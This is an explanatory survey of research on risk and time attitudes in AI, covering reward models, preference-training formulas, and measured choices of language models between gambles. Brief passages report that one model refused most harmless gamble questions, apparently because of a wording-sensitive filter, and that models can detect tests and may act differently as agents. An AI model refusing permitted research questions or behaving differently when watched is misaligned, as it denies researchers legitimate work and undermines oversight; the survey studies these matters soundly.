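Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. This affects how risk is treated, because choosing an answer without knowing who is asking is a gamble over kinds of user. Expected utility would average the answer's utility across kinds of user, whereas the Borda count averages its percentile, the share of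 possible answers that each kind of user likes less.

If each user's utilities form a bell curve, percentiles change quickly in the middle and hardly at all at the extremes. Suppose one answer is two standard deviations below average for every user, and another is one below for half the users and six below for the rest. The second is much worse on average (−3.5 against −2), but the reward model scores it higher because its Borda count is 7.9% and the first answer's is 2.3%. The scores are therefore risk-seeking about who the user is when the answers are bad and, by the same reasoning, risk-averse when they are good. Individual raters need not have either attitude. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that underweighting extreme utilities is not always a fault, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

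The scores rank answers by expected utility if the variation from hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and a few technical requirements are met. The theorem guarantees only the order of the answers, not their spacing. No method can recover even that order from comparisons alone in every case.

Their proposed remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. The best version of the new method did so for 32.1% when it used the average of each range. When it used the 1st percentile instead, the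 figure fell to 13.4%, because answers that were helpful but harmful had wide ranges. Either way, it picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot on them. The added caution also applies to disagreement between raters, so it wouldn't stop a model from preferring a risky answer that every rater liked.

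### Do raters judge results or decisions?

Engineers also use comparisons to train robots and game-playing agents, where raters watch two short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. If nothing is left to chance, this is

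regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best return available from a given situation. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

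Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They taught 50 participants the dollar reward for each event and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The regret model predicted the choices better than partial return did, with an average error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Random guessing would score 0.69. The advantage is modest and comes from one simple task, but it suggests that people consider what a clip leads to as well as what happens in it.

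Whether raters judge results or decisions also affects what comparisons can reveal about risk. For example, raters might compare three clips in which an assistant takes a sure $40, flips a coin and wins $100, or flips it and gets nothing. Raters who judge results put the $100 clip first and the clip with no winnings last, whether they are bold or cautious. Raters who judge decisions reveal their attitude to risk, because cautious ones prefer the $40 clip to both flips, even the winning one, while bold ones prefer both flips to the $40.

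Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet raters who reliably pick the better result answer identically in both cases. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Their delivery game involved no chance, so it couldn't show which way people tend to judge. The difference would matter a great deal for the chatbot with the bridges, because raters who judge results reward a lucky guess in full, while those who judge decisions might mark it down.

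### How far ahead does training on single replies look?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that engineers typically have a chatbot's reward model give one score to a whole reply and set the discount factor to 1 across its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one by one. Later parts of a reply therefore count as much as earlier ones.

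Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT trained them on each reply as if nothing followed it. This amounts to a discount factor of 0 from one turn of the conversation to the next, a choice the paper calls unexplained.

Suppose a student asks for help with an exercise. A full solution is worth 6 points now and nothing later. A hint is worth 4 now and 5 in the next turn, when the student solves a similar problem alone. A tutor with any discount factor above 0.4 should give the hint, but training only on immediate rewards favours the solution. The comparisons can't show which discount factor is right, because the partial return of a single step is the same under every factor.

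The factor of 0 does no harm if raters judge by regret. A rater who thinks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 values the hint at 8.5 and the solution at 6, so she prefers the hint. The hint's score then includes its benefit in the next turn, and a chatbot that picks the highest-scoring reply does what she wants. On this interpretation, which Knox and colleagues favour, the chatbot's patience comes from its raters, along with any mistakes they make about where a reply will lead. If raters judge only how well a reply reads, the chatbot learns to be short-sighted.

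Adding up the same scores over a whole conversation creates another problem. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions, but it can change which conversation has the higher total. If every reply scores 1 point, a conversation of ten replies totals 10 and one of two replies totals 2. If the developer subtracts 2 from every score, the totals become −10 and −2, and the shorter conversation scores higher. The comparisons don't determine the constant, so the system might end up prolonging conversations or cutting them short for reasons unrelated to the raters' judgments.

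### Prospect theory in the training formula

Some researchers put an attitude to risk into the training on purpose. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, borrows from prospect theory. It needs no pairs, only answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, and no separate reward model. The language model learns to maximise the average of

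- λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable answers
- λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable answers

Here r is the logarithm of how many times as likely the model is to give the answer as its starting version was, z₀ is a reference point based on the average change, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner, which increases risk aversion among gains and risk-seeking among losses. The two λ weights set the degree of loss aversion.

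Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. With the same data and starting model, KTO scored 53.5% on a school mathematics test and DPO scored 40.0%. Replacing KTO's S-curve with a straight line, which they call the risk-neutral version, lowered its mathematics score to 42.0% and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

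This is weak evidence for giving AI systems human attitudes to risk. With a straight line, the model can improve its training objective without limit by making an undesirable answer ever less likely, so the collapse probably reflects unstable training. The curve also applies to changes in the model's own probabilities, not to outcomes for users. The resemblance to human attitudes is only partial, because KTO weighs gains and losses equally by default. When the researchers gave undesirable answers twice the weight, the score on the reasoning tasks fell to 30.5%. They suggest extra weight on undesirable answers for tasks such as preventing toxic text. Later researchers have kept using KTO, and *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts it to make reasoning models more factual.

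Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that comparisons can't determine the values that prospect theory requires. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a request changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. But if the reference point stays fixed, that constant can turn losses into gains.

### Training on the worst answers

Another approach replaces the average score with CVaR, which averages only a chosen fraction of cases, those with the lowest scores. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The models had to finish film reviews positively and continue hostile online comments without toxicity. Training begins with all the answers in each batch, so the model sees some successes, and then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring ones.

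The researchers report better results than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50 for sentiment. The risk-averse model's scored +0.69 by calling the acting fantastic, which contradicted the review.

This method needs a separate model for each level of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes the level as an input. A small added network converts the chosen share of worst cases into a blend of extra parameters, which make up about 1% of the total. The researchers trained it on shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it on shares in between. Their main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters:

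| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk level as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Untrained, with the risk level in its prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

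Higher figures are better throughout. On film reviews, the cautious model, trained on the worst 10%, does better in bad cases but worse overall. On harmlessness it does better on both measures, so there was little reason to choose a less cautious setting. The adjustable model roughly matches the better of the two fixed models in every column. However, the review scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs, so small differences in those scores mean nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on automatic scorers, which are imperfect substitutes for human judgment.

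In both methods, the uncertain outcome is the score that the model's own answers will receive. A cautious setting makes low-scoring answers rarer, but a chatbot with that setting could still recommend a reckless investment if that recommendation scored well.

The two methods also define the worst cases differently. Liu and colleagues take the worst share of possible answers to each request, then average over requests. A chatbot that always names the same year for a given bridge, and is wrong about half the bridges, gives answers that don't vary within any one request. Its guesses are therefore still worth 2.5 points on average at every risk level, so changing the risk level does not discourage them. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst cases from batches that mix many requests, which would catch the wrong years but requires scores that are comparable across requests. The sentiment and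 toxicity scorers in their tests use one scale for all requests, but a reward model trained on comparisons can add a different constant to each request's scores, and those constants would affect which answers count as the worst.

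## What attitudes do current language models show?

A reward model's scores are only one influence on a finished chatbot, so researchers also measure its attitudes directly by offering it gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models from eight developers this way. In their basic question, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each version of the question 50 times, fitted a curve to the answers, and took the certainty equivalent to be the sure amount at which the model picks each option half the time. They then varied the wording, the stakes, the setting and who would receive the winnings.

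### The trend towards risk neutrality

The researchers also put this question to five generations of OpenAI models. Among the full-sized models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The paper treats 9.49 as exact risk neutrality rather than slight caution, even though the gamble averages 10 tokens, probably because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A risk-neutral model gambles when offered 9 but can choose either option when offered 10, since the two are then equal on average. Its fitted value is about 9.5 if it takes the sure 10 and about 10.5 if it gambles.

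The trend was less regular among smaller models. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, scored only 7.06, but all the GPT-5.6 models scored within half a token of neutrality.

Answers also became more stable. The researchers rewrote the question in 68 ways and changed the order of the options and the format of the answer. These changes hardly affected the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's shifted by up to about 1.5 tokens, depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. It had the highest figures for variation, including a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeated runs, against 0.03 or less for the others. The paper's text calls it "substantially more stable" than the others, but this seems to be a slip.

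Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends arise because newer models increasingly choose by calculating the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. In support of this, older GPT models were closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

But poor arithmetic does not fully explain why older models departed from neutrality. The researchers had two other models classify the reasoning in 13,538 answers that rejected the option with the higher average. Most models, old and new, stated an average in nearly all of these answers, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often let details of the scenario outweigh it. Even among answers that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.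 This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they made their choices.

### Larger stakes and other people's money

Neutrality over a few tokens doesn't guarantee neutrality over millions of dollars. In another test, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table gives the risk premium, which is how far the certainty equivalent fell below the average:

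| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The prompt stated the average payoff, so arithmetic errors probably don't explain the growing caution. The simplest formulas don't fit it either. An agent with square-root utility and no other money has a premium of 6.7% at every stake, and an agent that values every dollar equally but gives the better result a weight below 50% also has a constant premium. With constant absolute risk aversion and α = 0.01, the premium would climb much more steeply than it did, from about 1% to almost 50%.

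Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the four more advanced models grow more cautious as the stakes rise. The models may be imitating people, who also grow more cautious as real stakes rise, or training may have made them more careful when more depends on a decision. In either case, someone who tests a model on a $1,000 account can't assume that it will treat her retirement savings the same way.

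Some models also change their answers according to who benefits. These are certainty equivalents for the 20-token gamble when the winnings go to different recipients:

| Model | Itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
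| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were all most cautious when choosing for a person, though they may not have been as cautious as any particular user would want. Llama's shift may mean little, since a neutral agent could score either 9.5 or 10.5 depending on how it broke ties. The other three models in the study, like GPT-5.6, showed no clear difference between recipients.

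Models tended to become more cautious when the researchers said that the tokens would determine something else, such as how much computing power an AI received or how much money a person received. Of 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 were toward more caution.

### Two exceptions from one developer

The study also included 13 realistic scenarios, in fields such as medicine, farming and the management of AI systems. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in all except one about a teachers' pension fund. The fund could take a sure return (5.5% a year in one version) or an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in this scenario and five others. Its stated reason in the pension scenario was that the fund owed fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them.

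Older models were also sensitive to context. Details of the setting changed GPT-4o's answers in ten cases but GPT-5.6's in only one. Opus 5's sensitivity to context is therefore unusual mainly among current models. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are also exceptions to the trend towards neutrality, because they were more cautious than their predecessors on gambles described only in numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5's attitude to risk remains unknown because it often refused to answer. It refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person, whereas Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions. The paper describes Opus 5.5 as even more risk-averse than Opus 5 because of these refusals, but refusing to answer isn't the same as taking the sure amount. Opus 5.5 refused a question about AI autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first,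 which suggests that a safety filter was reacting to the wording. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis.

### Choosing without time to reason

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, most of them older or smaller than those above. Each model chose between investment portfolios and had to answer with a single letter. A portfolio had an average return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the return varies, both in per cent. For some models, the researchers could read the internal scores for each letter, which show how strongly the model leans towards it. For the others, they estimated this from repeated answers. They then fitted the formula

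V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a β of zero means risk neutrality. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. To see what the differences amount to, suppose that one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The second is better only if β is below about 0.0057. By their fitted values, GPT-4o mini (0.004) would choose the second portfolio and GPT-4o (0.007) the first.

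The models' rankings were mostly consistent. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But irrelevant features of the question affected the strength of their preferences. When both answer letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one letter. This is harmless by itself, but adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two also changed the odds between the original pair, which is more serious. Gemma 4 had the worst average score, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15.

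The models in this test may look more cautious than GPT-5.6 does on tokens partly because the choices were about investment, the only setting that made GPT-5.6 clearly risk-averse. They also had no chance to reason, which may have made them more cautious. Older GPT models were also more cautious in Rethink Priorities' tests when they answered immediately. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came close to a risk-neutral maximiser, while conversational models' choices were harder to predict.

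### Is a cautious model cautious everywhere?

A model's caution can vary with the task while its rank among other models stays the same. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for such a stable ranking by giving six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a simulated drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and dividing money between safe and volatile assets. Participants also rated the danger or risk from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare how they acted when they thought a situation equally dangerous. These ratings help with a problem in the inverse reinforcement learning experiments, where the cautious drivers may simply have overestimated the chance that the other car would brake.

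Five of the models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the drone ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other rankings, which could easily be chance with so few models. The drone measure also compares how often a pilot corrects its course with how often it moves forward, so it may partly reflect flying skill.

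The models differed less from one another than the people did, and none came near the boldest or most cautious human participants. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's differences, but they did not test this explanation by comparing models before and after such training.

### How post-training changes risk attitudes

Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text-predicting model into a useful assistant, can change how the model describes its attitude to risk. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested whether making a model more ethical also makes it more cautious. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. Before this training, most of its answers described it as risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, 98% of its answers described it as risk-averse.

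The new training made the model more cautious in its choices as well as in how it described itself. It put less of an imaginary sum into a bet that would either double the stake or lose it, and telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change. The researchers also had it predict companies' investment from their earnings calls. Its average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001, and the scores no longer predicted what companies spent.

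This result shows that ethical training can cause caution, at least in one small, old model, but not that it always does. Developers also train GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to be helpful and avoid harm, yet both are close to neutral on most questions.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models at different stages of training. The behaviour of models trained to follow instructions fitted some standard utility functions. Models without that training, and models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, fitted them less well. Post-training may therefore make a model's risk attitude harder to describe with a standard utility function, as well as making the model more or less cautious. Further training had a stronger and more stable effect on models' risk attitudes than instructions or examples in the prompt.

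Training can also target a precise attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios it hadn't seen. They say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both fall just outside, though the misses are too small to matter in practice. The training also nearly removed the model's bias towards one letter. They tested only portfolio choices, so the new attitude might not carry over to other decisions. A model trained towards constant absolute risk aversion would also need testing on other kinds of decisions.

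### Are language models patient?

Researchers know less about how models treat delay than risk, and their results conflict. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) fitted the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) to models' choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models tested discounted more steeply than people.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they gave newer models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models' values of k were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At k = 0.013, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, and at k = 0.002 it is worth about $94. The two studies used different models, sums and delays, so we can't conclude from them that models have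 become more patient. Writing out its reasoning made one small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) focused on the shape of models' discount curves. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and better than an exponential one. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. The researchers concluded that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but this weight depends on the discount rate, k, as well as the curve's shape. With k = 1 per month, for example, a payment a year away would keep only 8% of its value. Every choice included an immediate payment, so the test couldn't show whether a model that had chosen to wait would switch to the earlier payment as it approached.

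Two questions can distinguish an extra preference for immediate rewards from steady impatience. *Artificial Finance* (2025) uses a two-parameter model in which a reward t periods away has a weight of βδᵗ (β here is not the risk parameter above). If a chatbot would need at least $110 in one year or $200 in ten years to give up $100 now, then δ⁹ = 110/200, so δ is about 0.94 and β is about 0.97. The chatbot would discount rewards by about 6% for each year of delay, plus a further 3% for any that aren't immediate.

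A discount rate fitted to a model's answers means little if those answers are erratic. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not respond to delays and rewards for waiting in the orderly way that normal discounting requires. *EconEvals* (2025) addresses this problem by reporting a reliability score alongside each model's implied interest rate.

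Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models would take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, when only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline. The small Qwen model at the centre of the study chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of where that option appeared in the question. Only some of the most advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

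Even consistent choices about money need not reveal time preference. A person who can earn 5% a year on her savings is better off taking $100 today than $104 in a year, however patient she is, because the $100 will have grown to $105 by then. A chatbot that has learned about interest rates may choose the $100 on her behalf for the same reason, even if it has no impatience of its own.

### Do answers about gambles predict behaviour?

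A chatbot that says it would take a sure $40 over a gamble might still take large risks when managing an account. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what they do as agents, and note that models can often detect when they are being tested. They have not yet checked whether their own measurements predict risky behaviour such as cheating on a task or breaking safety rules.

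It is also unclear whose attitude the answers reflect. Training data contain many reports of experiments on how people gamble with money, so a model may be repeating typical human answers or guessing what its user would want. Most models also have no use for money. Tokens avoid some of these associations, but they are no more useful to a model, so it may treat the question as an arithmetic exercise.

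Rethink Priorities' tests used even odds, so they also don't show how models treat small chances of disaster. A model might be neutral about a 50% chance and still ignore, or greatly exaggerate, a 1% chance. The researchers say such cases are of particular interest for safety and need further study.

The hardest problem is that an apparent attitude to risk may be a view about the outcomes. In one scenario, Opus 5 could either make 14% of its decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80% or 10% that way. The gamble averages 45%, so choosing the 14% counted as strong risk aversion. But Opus 5 wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its mistakes. If that was its real reason, it may not have regarded 80% as better than 14%. Asking it to choose between a sure 80% and a sure 14% would help show whether it did.

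## Whose attitudes should an AI acting for others adopt?

Several of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became more cautious when a person would receive the winnings. That caution would suit Kate, who books the safe restaurant, but not Nate, who prefers to take risks. A developer who sets an AI's risk attitude on purpose has to decide whether it should be the user's, her own, or one that she would require of anybody.

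### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy agent represents its user, as an estate executor represents a client, and copies her attitude to risk as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developers chose, though the user may be able to pick from a short menu. Their example of a menu is a broker's list of three portfolios, with hypothetical results for 1970–2014:

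| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Average yearly return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% |

An investor can use this table without knowing any decision theory. She can't choose an all-stock portfolio, because the broker doesn't offer one. Compromises between the two models are also possible, such as a proxy that doesn't copy extreme attitudes, or a tool whose default moves partway towards its user's attitude.

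The choice between a tool and a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet without telling her, and she ends up slightly richer than safe investments would have made her. If she was cautious only as a way to get money, she has lost nothing she values, and a tool with a different strategy could serve her just as well. But if she also minds having her savings gambled with, the bet harmed her even though it succeeded, which favours a proxy that shares her attitude to risk.

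Proxies have another advantage when an assistant acts in someone's name. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings for a careful person misrepresents her if it takes risks she never would. But a developer can publish a track record for a tool, such as how often users of the bold version of a travel assistant miss flights, and no such record exists for a proxy fitted to one person. A tool may also serve a user's wider aims better. Someone who turns down every risky investment, one at a time, may retire with much less than she wanted, and a proxy that shared her attitudes would turn down the same investments.

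### Can a language model act out someone else's caution?

A proxy has to turn what it knows about a user into choices she would make. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this on two small, older models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They gave the models three tasks involving 400 invented people, each with a short biography.

In the first task, the models classified each person's risk attitude. Llama called 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women, and it called older people risk-averse more often than younger ones. In the second, the models role-played each person and divided $10 between a stock fund and government bonds. Llama put an average of $6.33 into stocks when role-playing men and $5.11 when role-playing women. In the third, the models gave certainty equivalents for a series of gambles, and the researchers fitted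 prospect theory to the answers. The differences vanished here, with a fitted exponent for gains of 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. Llama could therefore classify a person as risk-averse without valuing gambles as a risk-averse person would.

Success on the first two tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted the answers as reasonable for matching average differences between groups, while a proxy has to match one person. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, which would be wrong for many real women. The researchers report that further training made the models' choices fit the personas better, but the training labels came from the same classification task, so the training could teach a model to act on the stereotype more reliably.

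### Liability and third parties

A developer would bear some responsibility for what an AI does even if the AI were a perfect proxy. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence, failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, from recklessness, knowing about a risk and not taking adequate precautions. On this account, a developer who releases an assistant without testing how it handles risky choices is negligent. One who knowingly offers an assistant that puts people's savings into lottery tickets may be reckless, even if some users ask for it. A user who makes an informed choice from a menu takes on some, but not all, of the responsibility.

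Developers may be tempted to arrange for the user to take the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The US safety board named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and her co-authors conclude that a user who has to approve an AI's plan at the last second hasn't really endorsed it, whatever the law says.

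The case for copying a user's attitude is weakest when other people bear the risk. Someone who is extremely averse to being late might own a car that copies her attitude. The car will drive 30 mph over the speed limit if that gives the best chance of arriving on time, endangering other people to reduce her risk of being late. Limits on risks to third parties therefore have to come from somewhere other than the user's preferences.

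An AI's attitude to risk can also affect other people less directly. If many AI traders take more risk than most people would, cautious people may have to take more risk themselves to compete.

### One gamble or a hundred

A developer makes many more decisions at once than a user does. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an AI system acts for. It could act for the person who would otherwise have made each decision, or for a designer or regulator who settles thousands of decisions with one rule.

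In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 lives on average, but Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose the first, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Suppose a designer has to write one rule for a hundred independent cases of this kind. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. Thoma thinks insisting on the certain 100 would be unreasonably cautious.

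The designer can reach this conclusion while being just as risk-averse as the coordinator. If both value every life equally and weight probabilities by r(p) = p², a single attempt at the second accident is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than 1, but a hundred attempts taken together are worth about 141 lives, which is more than 100.

How close the designer should come to risk neutrality depends on the odds and the number of cases. Thoma also mentions a version in which the chance of saving three people is 34%, for an average of 1.02 lives. Over a hundred cases, the riskier rule would then have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. That chance would fall below 1% only after roughly 27,000 cases. A designer with constant absolute risk aversion over lives who prefers the safe option in a single case will also prefer it over any number of cases. Thoma's argument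 succeeds against this designer only if we agree that such an attitude is unreasonable.

As with bets by many copies of one model, the cases must also be independent. If every team relies on the same map, and the map has an even chance of being wrong, the riskier rule saves either 300 people or nobody. The designer then faces the coordinator's original gamble with stakes a hundred times larger and has the same reason to be cautious.

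### Which view should set the objective?

Thoma finds problems with both options. If the AI adopts the designer's view, companies or regulators take over decisions that people used to make for themselves, and on which reasonable people disagree. Users must then accept choices they would never have made. If it adopts the user's view, the designer has to ignore what she knows about the combined outcome, and more people will almost certainly die. Sharing responsibility is also awkward, because one of them would have to answer for a rule that makes sense only from the other's position. Thoma adds that developers who train a system to maximise the expected value of its objective have in effect adopted the designer's view, usually without arguing for it.

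The answer seems to depend heavily on whether anyone pools the results. In the rescue example, the total matters because each life counts equally. When money goes into separate accounts, how it is distributed also matters. Suppose 1,000 users each have to choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100. If the assistant always flips, the users gain about $50,000 in total instead of $40,000, but around 500 of them get nothing and have no claim on the winners' money.

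Suppose a designer must choose, on behalf of a thousand users, between giving each a sure $40 and giving each an independent coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If every user weights a probability p as p², each values the flip at $25. Adding up these valuations gives $25,000 for the flips, so the designer chooses the sure sums. If she instead adds up the dollars and applies the same weighting to the total, she values the flips at about $49,100 and chooses them. The first method is easier to justify to the users, because each of them would have taken the $40. The second suits a public service or a company with a single budget. It also suits a user who faces a thousand such flips herself, since the long-run arguments for accepting them apply to her as they do to the company.

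### People whose attitudes are unknown

Developers often have to choose a setting before they know anything about the user. Lara Buchak proposes assuming that a person has the most cautious attitude within reason, unless we know otherwise. Clatterbuck and colleagues report her example of a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all rather have taken the risk.

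The words "within reason" exclude extreme caution. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) imagines someone who would value success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer. If she has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law, either career is a reasonable choice, but if her chance in music were 98%, choosing law would be unreasonable. Buchak has suggested, as a rough limit, that a reasonable person might count the worse half of the possible results five times as heavily as the better half. An assistant with that attitude would value a coin flip for $100 at about $17.

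Clatterbuck and her co-authors object that this default ignores what people lose by missing good opportunities. The assistant just described would take a sure $20 over the flip, which costs a risk-neutral user $30 on average. Under Buchak's rule, that loss is less serious than exposing a cautious user to an unwanted gamble. But caring more about losses than about missed gains is already risk-averse, so the rule seems to presuppose the attitude it recommends. The default is easier to defend when users can change it. A bold user can then correct the assistant after a few overly cautious choices, whereas a cautious user may not be able to recover what a bold assistant has lost.

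### Future generations

People who haven't been born can't change a setting or tell us how they feel about risk. Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting them, such as those on climate policy, should be very cautious. Suppose a strict policy leaves a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise produces 80 units of value, while a lax one leaves a 30% chance and otherwise produces 110. If disaster counts as zero, the lax policy has the higher average, 77 against 72. If the probability of avoiding disaster is squared to give the bad outcome more weight, the strict policy scores higher, 64.8 against 53.9. Unlike a rule based only on the worst case, this method still counts the value lost to precautions, so the lax policy would score higher if it produced 140 units when disaster was avoided.

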